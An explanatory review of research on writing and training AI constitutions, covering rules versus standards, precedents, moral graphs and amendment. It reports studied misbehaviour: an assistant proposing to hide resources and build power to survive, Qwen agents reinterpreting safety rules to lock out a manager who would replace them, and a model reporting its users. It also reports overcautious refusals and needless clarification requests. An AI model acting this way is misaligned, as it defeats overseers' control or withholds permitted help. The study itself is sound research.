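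On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, copies trained on documents about good AIs and copies trained on documents about bad AIs did about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests with tools and longer tasks, the copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of good behaviour more prominent without teaching the model whether to behave well or badly.

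OpenAI's documents told stories about AIs rather than setting out a constitution, and no demonstrations of good behaviour followed them. Li and colleagues also found that documents achieved much less without demonstrations. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour even when only general chat training came next. The later reinforcement learning also differed, with Anthropic's rewarding harmless answers, which reinforced the documents, and OpenAI's rewarding correct solutions to unrelated problems. In the charter experiments, what the model had read lost its influence when the final training conflicted with it. Across these studies, midtraining seems to help most when later training agrees with it or leaves the question open.

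Model size explains less. The charter documents had no effect on the smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they may only work above a minimum size. Baines and colleagues found that a few contrary examples could overturn the documents' effect in models of 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters.

The kind of rule probably matters a lot. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, without using documents. The model improved on 44 of 53 other tests. A model trained only on conversations about health also became less deceptive elsewhere, and one trained without health or science conversations still gave better answers about health. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani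 and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core results with one open model but found much weaker effects in others.

Honesty is a familiar idea in much of what a model is trained on, so further training on a few honest answers may strengthen a tendency it already has. Many of the public's principles, such as those on truthfulness, are also familiar and have a good chance of carrying over to new cases. But a crowd contributes most when its members know something that the developer doesn't and the model hasn't learned. The former prisoners who wanted an assistant to send people to a lawyer before a parole officer were drawing on experience that few people share. A specific rule like that is closer to the clauses of the charter, such as the one that says deferrals break ties, which a model could not infer from human writing in general. A model may need training on examples of such a rule before it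 follows it reliably.

A model trained on examples of a rule may carry it over to new cases where it does not belong. Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, which is also one of the principles in the public constitution. Each training example was sensible, but nearly all of them contained an unclear question. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Examples of when not to apply a rule may therefore be as necessary as examples of applying it.

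None of these studies used crowd-written rules, and midtraining would raise a further problem for a crowd. It requires thousands of documents that explain the rules, while the public constitution consists of 75 short principles without reasons. Someone, in practice probably a model, would have to decide why a response should be the "least scary", perhaps because threats harm people or because fear is bad in itself. A model that learned the first reason might tell a ghost story, while one that learned the second would refuse. In the cheese experiment, two models ended up with different values when only the explanation in the documents differed. Even if participants approved every principle and every demonstration, whoever wrote the documents could still determine what the model learned from them.

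## Broad principles, detailed rules or stated reasons: which carry further

The public constitution's 75 principles are short and come without reasons. Its drafters could have made them broader still, broken them into detailed subrules, or explained what each one was for. Lawyers call broad requirements standards and detailed ones rules. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers know beforehand what it forbids. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides exactly what it requires only when judging how somebody drove.

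The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to settle the details in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because everyone who acts under it, and every judge who applies it, must work out what it requires. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how often the same kind of case comes up. If $C_r$ and $C_s$ are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and $a_r$ and $a_s$ the costs of applying each one once, the rule becomes cheaper after

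$$n=\frac{C_r-C_s}{a_s-a_r}$$

cases. Suppose an office wants guidance on what its staff may tell each other about absent colleagues. "Respect their privacy" takes an hour to agree on, and ten minutes of thought each time a doubtful case arises. A page of rules on illness, pay and family matters takes 40 hours to write and one minute to apply. The difference in drafting is 39 hours, or 2,340 minutes, and the page saves nine minutes a case, so it pays for itself after 260 cases. An office with five doubtful cases a year should stick to the standard.

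An AI assistant with millions of users will meet any common question more than 260 times in a morning, which favours writing a detailed rule for it. But drafters can't write a detailed rule for a situation that nobody has met yet. The calculation also leaves out mistakes. The ban on repeating anyone's travel plans was easy to apply but gave the wrong answer about the sister's flight.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law wants when they can easily find out its content before they act. Constitutional AI only partly fits this account. The feedback model determines what "most respectful" means during training, so the assistant's behaviour is already settled by the time anyone uses it. But neither users nor the people who voted for the words can look that meaning up. For them the principle remains a standard, and they learn what it means by seeing what the assistant does.

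### How Anthropic and OpenAI defend their documents

Anthropic has moved towards standards with explanations. Its 2023 constitution included instructions such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. When the company replaced it in January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Askell and Carlsmith argue in the new text that judgment can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations in ways that fixed rules can't. They admit that relying on judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document's primary audience is Claude and that much of it discusses the reasons behind the values.

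OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. In its March 2026 account of the document, OpenAI considers the objection that a clever enough model could work out good behaviour from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". It agrees that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but denies that intelligence alone can settle a trade-off between values on which people disagree. If the short goal is the only rule, people who dislike what the model refuses also have nothing to argue about, because the boundary exists only inside the model. OpenAI considers a rule good if one reader can write an answer to a realistic request and another can recognise that answer as clearly following or breaking the rule.

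Anthropic and OpenAI are partly answering different questions. Anthropic mostly asks what will make a model behave well, while OpenAI mostly asks what will let people predict, check and change its behaviour. A crowd that writes a constitution needs answers to both, because it wants the model to behave well in new cases and also wants to know whether the company did what it agreed to do.

Each company also uses some of the other's approach. Askell and Carlsmith favour clear rules where errors would have severe consequences, a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution therefore includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. OpenAI starts the Spec with general aims that help resolve ambiguities, and concedes that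 explicit rules will never capture everything that matters. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions, such as communicating uncertainty well and avoiding unpleasant surprises. Some of its detailed rules have already become unnecessary. For example, the Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

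OpenAI's drafting advice is to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". The 2023 experiment kept only what both opinion groups supported, and this kind of vote tends to hide disagreements.

### A constitution with one idea in it

Most of this debate has been philosophical, but a few experiments bear on it. In the earliest, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single principle about as broad as possible, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list. They worded the principle in nine ways and drew one wording at random for each comparison.

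The researchers compared the broad principle with 20 specific ones, four for each of five worrying traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, risk-taking, and insistence on an identity of one's own. Two preference models, which score answers during training, were trained on the same questions and pairs of answers. The feedback model had chosen the better answer in each pair using the specific principles for one preference model and the broad principle for the other, so any difference between the two came from the wording of the principles.

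Kundu and colleagues then gave both preference models nine sets of about 1,000 test questions and counted how often they scored the harmless answer higher. On some traits the broad principle did almost as well as the specific ones. It did worst on insistence on identity, where it was right a little under 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers suggest this is because the good of humanity has no obvious connection with whether a chatbot claims an identity. That explanation is plausible, since a model can derive "don't seize power" from concern for humanity, but a preference that doesn't follow from that general aim has to be written down.

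The broad principle carried over surprisingly well to ordinary harmful content. A preference model trained with it on a wider range of questions about AI traits picked the less harmful of two answers more often than one trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harm. Smaller models also learned to recognise ordinary harm fairly well, but only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was good at identifying the worrying traits. Today's leading models are far more capable, so the need for a large model probably matters less now, except for developers who use small models as judges.

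Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants with these scores. When they included data on helpfulness, crowdworkers found the assistant trained on the broad principle nearly as harmless as one trained on the original list of principles about harmful content. Asked what it would do if others wanted to take something essential to its survival, the assistant trained on the list suggested hiding the thing, making allies and building up its own power. The assistant trained on the broad principle replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive. But the preference model for the broad principle had learned from thousands of questions about power and survival, while the one for the list had learned from attempts to provoke harmful content, so the choice of questions may explain as much of the difference as the choice of principle.

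The broad principle had some effects nobody had asked for. Without the helpfulness data, the assistant became evasive as training continued. Even with the data, it declined to give an opinion on almost anything. When asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", it answered that people should decide such issues, though none of the nine wordings mentions political neutrality.

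Kundu and colleagues regard this freedom as a potentially huge problem, because the model decides what is good for humanity, and its interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. They also warn that a model trained this way can look robustly harmless and still fail unpredictably. One of the nine wordings is a question about which response is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Nadeem and colleagues later suspected, without proof, that this phrase encouraged Claude Opus 4 to report its users.

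OpenAI rejects the idea outright. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. A model that pursued it would have to decide which of its users' instructions served humanity, and OpenAI would in effect be judging morality for everyone. This objection applies even if the model is very good at deciding what serves humanity. It is perhaps the decisive objection for a crowd, because a thousand people who wrote "do what's best for humanity" would have handed over almost every choice they had gathered to make.

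### The same five rules, with reasons or with subrules

Li and colleagues compared the two companies' approaches most directly. They wrote three constitutions around the same five rules. One contained just the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many subrules. The two longer versions were the same length. They then trained Qwen models on documents about each constitution and on demonstrations, using equal amounts of text, and tested the models in the role of the email agent that faces replacement.

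Both additions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The researchers also examined the models' reasoning and found that some had reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful act. In a hypothetical case, an agent with a rule to protect company data might cite it to justify locking out the manager who plans to replace it. The table shows how often models reinterpreted the rules in this way.

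| Constitution | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

In Qwen2.5, the reasons clearly reduced misuse more than the subrules did. Qwen3 had little misuse to remove, so the two are hard to separate there. The Qwen2.5 result makes sense because a subrule blocks the excuses its author thought of, while a reason makes it harder to pretend that a rule about protecting people supports hurting someone. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training examples worked much better when the assistant in them discussed its ethics as well as behaving properly.

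Reasons may not always beat subrules. Each type of constitution had only one version, so the outcome may depend on how well each was written. The tests all involved an agent tempted to protect itself or its goals, and explaining why the rules deserve to be followed directly addresses that temptation. An assistant that refuses to write a ghost story has no such temptation and may just misunderstand what "scary" was meant to cover. A reason would probably help there too, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

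Stated reasons also have a drawback that these tests could not reveal. They give a model grounds for departing from a rule as well as for keeping it. If the ban on repeating travel plans were explained as a way to protect people from stalkers, the assistant could sensibly tell the user when her sister's flight lands. It could also tell a stalker who claims to be the sister's worried brother. Askell and Carlsmith would keep a firm rule against this kind of manipulation.

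Writing a rule as absolute doesn't guarantee that a trained model will treat it as absolute. In the experiment with the AI clerk that assigns ships' crews, Baines and colleagues varied the price gap between the crew the charter required and the cheapest crew. Models trained on demonstrations that fitted both the charter and profit followed the charter at about the same rate whatever the gap. After the researchers made 2 per cent of the demonstrations favour profit, the models followed the charter less often as the gap grew, treating it as one consideration among others even though its text had not changed.

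### The wording people prefer and the wording models follow

Phrasing matters too, and Kyrychenko and colleagues studied it at two stages. Before any training, they had a small model, Llama-3-8B, use each of 185 principles to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. On average, the model chose the answer people had preferred 57.8 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

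Principles that described something to seek, such as "most reliable", matched people's choices more often than principles that described something to avoid, such as "least unreliable". The odds of a match were 27 per cent higher (an odds ratio of 1.27), which is a smaller change than being 27 per cent more likely to match, as the researchers put it. If negative principles matched people's choices 55 per cent of the time, positive ones would match them about 61 per cent of the time. Principles about actions also did very slightly better than principles about character.

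After training a model on Anthropic's 58 principles, they found the reverse. Of the ten principles on which the trained model improved most over the original, eight described something to avoid. Of the ten on which it did worst, eight described something to seek. Two principles illustrate the reversal:

| Principle | Matched people's choices before training | Trained model's answer preferred to the original's |
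|---|---|---|
| Caution about medical advice | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Respect for human rights | 61.6% (harmlessness conversations) | 34.3% |

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear rules about actions more easily than abstract ideals. That may be right, but the effect of positive or negative wording is hard to separate from the effect of the subject. Four of the ten best results came from principles about avoiding offence to other cultures, and the worst came from a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. The training conversations were also attempts to get harmful answers, which give a model many chances to practise avoiding things and few to practise friendliness.

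The public constitution describes behaviour to encourage more often than Anthropic's does. Taken at face value, the two findings suggest that its principles would pick the answers people like slightly more often, but that a model trained on them would follow them less well. The study didn't test the public constitution, so the evidence is too thin for a firm prediction. Whether a principle is concrete may also matter more than whether it is worded positively. Rewriting "most friendly" as "least unfriendly" would hardly make it clearer, and the public model followed the positive principle "Asks for additional clarification" when it met the word "squirbly".

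The study's results on list length are more encouraging. Kyrychenko and colleagues grouped Anthropic's 58 principles by whether they tended to lead to the same answers, removed the redundant ones, and trained another model on the remaining 15. This model followed all 58 principles about as well as the first model did, and was better at resisting attempts to trick it into misbehaving, scoring 0.68 against 0.58. Adding more broad principles to a list may therefore achieve little, though this result does not cover adding detail to a single principle.

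### Definitions three hundred lines long

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested a highly detailed definition of harassment. They work for Cisco on systems that detect harmful conversations, and these systems need a definition that everyone applies in the same way. Theirs is more than 300 lines long and includes the elements that must be present, the order in which to check them, worked examples, and rulings on borderline cases such as fiction with no real target or anger directed at an AI.

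Six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full document. The table shows how many conversations per thousand each model labelled differently from Claude Opus 4.6 on whether somebody intended harassment.

| Model | Paragraph | Full definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
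| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

For GPT-5.4 Mini, disagreement fell by a factor of 57, the largest drop in the study. It fell less for Nano, the smallest model, because Nano tended to react to harmful keywords and overlook the exceptions that followed.

He and colleagues had already reduced disagreement by rewording rules, sometimes by making them so easy to satisfy that there was little left to dispute. Some of that may have happened here. Nearly all ordinary conversations are free of harassment, and a definition full of exceptions leaves fewer that could count, so the models can agree more often simply by labelling conversations as not harassment. However, the exceptions were deliberate decisions about what harassment should mean. In a separate test on a collection of harmful requests, most definitions of hate speech produced much the same labels whatever their length, because one sentence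 covers the essential point. Short definitions of non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to hacking, produced very different results from one another.

People applied the same long documents less consistently than the models did. Three trained annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in 30 per cent of those harmful requests, while three leading models disagreed in 8 per cent. For harassment the rates were nearly the same, at 4.3 per cent for the annotators and 3.8 per cent for the models. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators fell back on intuition. For example, they flagged death threats with no identifiable target, although the definition required one.

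The detailed definition removed much of the vagueness, but it also introduced conflicts in some places. The researchers checked a sample of the 191 disputes that remained among the leading models. In most of the sampled cases, each model cited a different passage of the same document. One passage might count a slur against a conversation, for example, while another made an exception for educational discussion.

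Labelling a conversation is easier than conducting one, and consistent labels can still be wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that detailed rules make models agree about the kinds of case the drafters have seen, but it provides little evidence about new kinds.

### What a crowd could supply

Short principles are the easiest for a crowd to produce. Many of the statements in 2023 were a single sentence, which other participants could judge in a few seconds. The organisers did not ask for reasons, and nobody drafted subrules.

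Voting on subrules would be tedious but possible. If each of the 75 principles had ten subrules, there would be 750 statements to judge instead of the 275 that passed moderation. To give each one as many votes as in 2023, every participant would have to vote about 104 times instead of 38. Writing 750 subrules that fit together would be harder. Berlin and Swanda needed many rounds of revision to write consistent rules for a single category, with AI doing most of the drafting. A person pointed out errors in plain words, such as "this should not be flagged, it is professional criticism", and a model then rewrote the relevant passages and checked them against the rest.

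Laypeople could give that sort of direction well, but they would find it much harder to check the result, since trained annotators struggled to apply one such definition. A crowd that approved 75 of these definitions would be trusting the drafters, much as the 2023 participants trusted the researchers who reworded their statements. The detail that helps a model apply a text consistently can also make the text too difficult for its supposed authors to check.

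Reasons are easier to collect, and OpenAI's 2025 participants explained their rankings. But people who agree on a rule may not agree on why. Suppose 90 per cent of each of two opinion groups supports "respect privacy", half because leaked secrets hurt people and half because people should control information about themselves. The principle scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes, but each reason scores 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, and fails. The reasons also lead to different answers. If the absent teammate's email mentions that he has just won a marathon, the assistant may include that in the handover note under the first reason, because the news is unlikely to hurt him, but under the second it should let him share the news himself.

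A developer could record both reasons and leave the model to weigh them, which would at least acknowledge the disagreement. Choosing one would give the model a clearer lesson, but the constitution would then justify the principle with an argument that half its supporters had never made.

Asking every participant for principles, detailed rules and reasons is probably the wrong approach. By Kaplow's reasoning, a crowd should spend its time on detailed rules for questions that come up often. By Askell and Carlsmith's, it should spend that time on questions where a mistake would be grave. The former prisoners who worked with CIP already knew why an assistant should send people to a lawyer before a parole officer, and could have explained it in a sentence.

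## Adding cases, precedents and amendments to the rules

A crowd can add to its constitution or amend it over time. Courts apply short, old texts with the help of thousands of earlier decisions, and legislatures amend laws that turn out badly. Several researchers have proposed similar methods for AI. Some would keep decided cases alongside the principles, which mainly helps when a principle is vague. Others would record which value people think should guide a given kind of situation, which helps when principles conflict. Others would amend the text whenever a test exposes a gap.

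### How a decided case narrows a rule

A precedent is an earlier decision that serves as an example or a rule for later ones. In common law countries such as England and the United States, some precedents are binding, so a judge may have to follow a decision she thinks was wrong. Caputo summarises Hart's view that courts fill in a rule's meaning by deciding doubtful cases one at a time.

Suppose the people who wrote "respect privacy" appoint a panel to decide what the office assistant may put in handover notes. For the teammate having chemotherapy, the panel rules that the note should give the dates of his absence but not the reason. Another teammate writes that her father has died and asks the user to let everyone know, and the panel rules that the note may mention the death. Two more cases come up before the panel can meet again. One teammate will miss a morning for a custody hearing. Another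 has epilepsy, and the covering colleague will spend a day alone with him at a remote site.

| What the email reveals | Did the teammate agree to share it? | Does the colleague need to know? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | no | no | leave it out |
| Bereavement | yes | no | include it |
| Custody hearing | no | no | leave it out, by analogy with the chemotherapy |
| Epilepsy | no | yes | open |

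The custody hearing case matches the chemotherapy case in both respects, so the assistant can settle it from the record, even though the word "privacy" is no more precise than before. The epilepsy case is harder because the colleague may need to know what to do during a seizure, whereas she could do her work without knowing about the chemotherapy. Neither precedent covers that combination, so the panel has to decide the case.

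The table makes this look more mechanical than it is, because somebody has already chosen the columns. For example, the assistant should leave out the teammate's marathon win if it considers only these two columns. Someone who thinks that privacy protects people from harm would add a third, for whether the news could hurt him, and might include it. Sunstein, who defends reasoning by analogy, concedes that any two things are alike in infinitely many ways, so "one needs a theory of relevant similarities and differences". Hart made the same point with the example of a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone which features of it to copy.

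### Why principles and cases need each other

Caputo concludes that cases give principles their content, while principles show which similarities between cases matter. The panel's decisions illustrate both points. At least two principles fit the first three rows of the table. One is that the assistant may share personal information only if the information's owner agrees, and the other is that it may share the information if the owner agrees or the colleague needs it. The two principles give different answers only in the epilepsy case.

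In Dworkin's theory of judging, a judge first discards any principle that doesn't fit the most important precedents, then chooses the remaining principle that gives the law its best moral justification. Here both principles fit. The precedents usefully narrow the panel's discretion to one clear question, but the panel must still choose between the teammate's control over his medical history and his safety.

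Sunstein prefers to stay close to the cases, because he thinks a sweeping principle lets a judge justify almost anything. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Justice Holmes offered analogies, but Sunstein argues that he was reasoning from a broad idea of the public welfare and never tested it against narrower principles. The case also shows that analogies do little to constrain a judge who has already decided on the result.

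For AI, Caputo suggests changing the platform that gathered the public's statements in 2023. When participants chose a principle, a model would generate cases where it applies, including some where it clashes with another principle, and the participants would decide them. If people who hold different principles choose the same outcome, the developer can use that outcome without settling whose reasons were right. Deciding cases would have shown the 2023 participants where they understood the same word differently. It could also produce the ranking of principles that their constitution lacked. Caputo says the proposal still needs experiments.

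### Building a stock of cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the idea from the University of Washington, describes how to collect cases and people's judgments on them. It starts with 33 legal questions that somebody might ask an AI, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company says the company collects and sells data from its millions of users, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

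Twenty legal experts then met in six online workshops to discuss which of five types of response would be appropriate: a warning about the content policy, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, or a question to the user. They also listed the details that affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play, what kind of data it collects, and whether its advertisers collect data too. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the case by changing one detail at a time. In one version the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Finally, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of response was, and correct any versions that made no sense.

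OpenAI's 2025 survey also asked people to judge answers to prompts, but the company used the judgments to revise its rules. Feng and colleagues propose keeping the judged cases so that a model could use them to answer similar questions. Their paper describes the process with examples, but does not test whether access to the cases improves a model's behaviour.

The number of judgments needed could become a problem. Suppose each of the 33 cases has five important details, and each detail has three possible versions. Changing one detail at a time gives about 500 cases. But details interact. For example, selling data may be acceptable if only adults play or if the data are trivial. Covering every combination takes 243 versions of each case, or about 8,000 in all. Each rater answers three questions about each of the five types of response, so rating every version once would take about 120,000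 answers. Few volunteers would answer many of these, so somebody has to decide which combinations people will see.

Whoever chooses the details gains influence over the result. Caputo, who has since begun working with the Washington team, objects that the experts narrowed the range of possible meanings when they chose them. The public could say what should happen if children play the game, but could not easily introduce a consideration that no lawyer had mentioned. Caputo would drop the experts and let a model generate variations from the public's principles. That removes the experts' influence but leaves a good deal to the model and to whoever writes its instructions. Cases could also come from an automated search, such as the stress tests that looked for requests on which leading models disagree.

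### Precedents against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding* (2023, final version 2025), two of the same researchers, Chen and Zhang, tested whether precedents guide decisions better than rules do. One task was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5, as a particular group of people would.

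Some participants worked from the community's written rules or from guidelines on toxicity. Others saw the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new case, along with the decision on each, and marked the relevant ones. The most common decision among the marked cases became the verdict. In a tie, the decision on the most similar case was used. GPT-4 Turbo also did both versions of the task.

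Chen and Zhang counted a verdict as correct if it matched what the moderators had done or the group's average rating. In four of the five groups, the 95 participants were right 16 to 23 percentage points more often with precedents than with rules, and GPT-4 Turbo was right 21 to 33 points more often. In the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, neither gain was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because its moderators tolerate many doubtful comments.

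Participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than those of people who had only the rules. The improvement appeared only when the marked cases were binding. People could apparently recognise similar earlier cases but departed from them when they judged for themselves. The dispute forum was again an exception, with free verdicts doing better than verdicts from the rules.

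This is good evidence that past decisions convey a group's habits better than its official rules do, although some of the samples were tiny. The largest gain for people, in the coronavirus forum, came from a single batch of ten comments. The test also measures agreement with past decisions, so if moderators had always removed a harmless kind of joke, removing the next one would count as correct.

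It also hides when precedents don't settle a case. If no retrieved case seems relevant, the most similar one still determines the answer. In the handover example, an assistant might consider both the chemotherapy and the bereavement relevant to the epilepsy, giving one vote for leaving it out and one for including it. The chemotherapy case would probably break the tie because it also concerns an illness and so has more similar wording. The colleague would then travel to the remote site without knowing about the seizures. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that a court would hear further argument when precedents conflict. An assistant could at least report the tie and ask the user, or send the case to the panel.

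### Which value is wiser in this situation

When principles conflict, people need to say which consideration should guide a particular situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed collecting these judgments in a "moral graph". They tried it with 500 people, who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation.

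Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If the participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to.

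The chatbot turned the replies into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, leaving out merely practical considerations. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open, but only their concern for whether the two of them can talk intimately there would go on a card. These cards are much more specific than the principles of 2023. "Honesty", for instance, could become separate cards about matching one's claims to the evidence, considering how the listener might misunderstand, and saying what one really feels even when that is difficult.

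Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added an arrow between the two values, labelled with the type of situation. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

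Klingefjord and colleagues identified the leading values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. If people judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, then C also gets some credit for A's win over B. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top of the ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgments, but it fell slightly in a simple vote count. The result is attractive because nobody had to appoint those women as experts in advance, but it concerns only one value and one question.

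The graph can resolve a conflict between two values if they turn out to apply in different situations, or if participants prefer a third value that balances them. About 4 per cent of the time neither happened, and the researchers left the choice to the model. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

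It is less clear that the values carry over to new situations. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants values from all three questions and asked which would be wise to apply to their own question. Participants picked values from their own question 38.2 per cent of the times they saw one, and values from the other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. This suggests the values are not tied to the question that produced them. But the researchers had chosen which values to show partly by their similarity to the participant's own value, which made a favourable answer more likely. The study also measured what people endorse and did not train a model on the graph.

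The stories are another weakness. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A persuasive story might win agreement for a change in either direction, so part of the ranking may reflect the slant of the stories. The researchers accept that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Giving other participants a story that runs the opposite way would be a fair check.

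The process also takes time. Participants typically needed 15 minutes, so 500 of them spent roughly 125 hours in total on three questions. A chatbot with millions of users has to handle far more kinds of situation than a crowd could cover at that rate.

### Amending rules after invented cases

Decided cases and moral graphs both start from situations already put to people. To find gaps, developers also have to look for situations that nobody has thought of. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, automated that search at Google DeepMind. They had the Gemini model write rules for robots from pictures of dangerous scenes, such as a chainsaw on a table. Gemini then generated a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process.

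In one example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, so the robot cannot perform surgery that would save a patient's life. An amendment about minimising harm lets the robot operate.

The researchers tested the constitutions by asking Gemini whether instructions to a robot broke them, and compared its verdicts with people's views on which instructions were undesirable. In a harder test, they told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. Gemini can't rely on its own sense of good and bad in that test, so correct verdicts have to come from the constitution's text. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after amendment.

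| Constitution | Rounds of amendment | Ordinary test | Swapped values | Average | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 generated rules | 5 | 79.1 → 86.7 | 58.4 → 74.6 | 68.7 → 80.6 | 2,990 → 33,776 |
| 128 generated rules | 10 | 85.6 → 87.7 | 63.4 → 80.9 | 74.5 → 84.3 | 12,520 → 297,982 |
| Asimov's three laws | 10 | 85.1 → 81.5 | 65.1 → 54.0 | 75.1 → 67.7 | 370 → 1,101 |

The amended set of 128 rules had the highest average of any constitution tested. Most of its improvement came in the test with swapped values, so amendment seems to have added to the text much that a well-behaved model would already do. In the ordinary test, Gemini scored 83.6 per cent with no constitution, though the question was worded slightly differently in that case. Asimov's laws did worse after amendment, which shows that amendments can do harm even when each one answers a real objection.

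Sermanet and colleagues also found that amended rules became more general and more alike. The amendment to the First Law shows how this can happen. The original ban is fairly clear, but "minimise harm" doesn't specify which harms count. The amendment closes a gap by making the rule vaguer, so someone has to interpret it.

A crowd would find it hard to supervise this process. Ten rounds on 128 rules produce up to 1,280 amendments, and the final text runs to roughly 50,000 words, more than twice the length of Anthropic's current constitution. The researchers insist that people should review a constitution before anyone uses it and have the final say. But people who can't read the whole text will rely on whoever drafts it, and in this case a model wrote the rules, the objections and the amendments.

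Even when the rules have been reviewed, the model applying them needs common sense. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because it counted the banana as fragile.

### Keeping disagreements in the text

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a standing procedure for amending the rules of AI models that a country builds for its own public, using Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose provisions and object to existing ones, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide.

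The committee would give every provision one of three labels. A provision is settled if deliberation produces a text without serious objections. It is contested if an identifiable group still disagrees over values, rather than facts, after informed discussion. The constitution would then include the main version and the minority's version side by side, noting who supports each and why. A provision is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave the matter open, for instance because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

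Under this scheme, the public constitution could have kept the two rival statements on the common good and individual liberty as a contested provision, so later readers would have known that people had considered the question and disagreed. Beltoft and colleagues leave it to the developers who train and deploy the model to decide how the assistant should act in such cases. Developers might have it present both views, follow the main version by default, or refer the matter to a person.

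The evidence for the scheme's robustness comes entirely from a simulation, with no real citizens, constitution or language model. The simulation has 1,000 imaginary citizens, some of them malicious, and a committee of 50. Developers hold half the committee's seats, and the researchers assume these developers are all honest. Each proposed provision has a hidden label as harmful or harmless, and a run passes if no more than 10 per cent of the provisions that get through are harmful. When the attackers proposed harmful provisions, at least 95 per cent of runs passed with up to 55 per cent of citizens malicious. The same was true with up to 80 per cent malicious when the attackers flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement.

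Much of this follows from the assumptions, as a short calculation (not in the paper) shows. In the simulation, honest members vote for a harmful provision 15 per cent of the time and malicious members 95 per cent of the time. If $m$ is the malicious share of the committee, the average vote for a harmful provision is

$$0.15(1-m)+0.95m=0.15+0.8m$$

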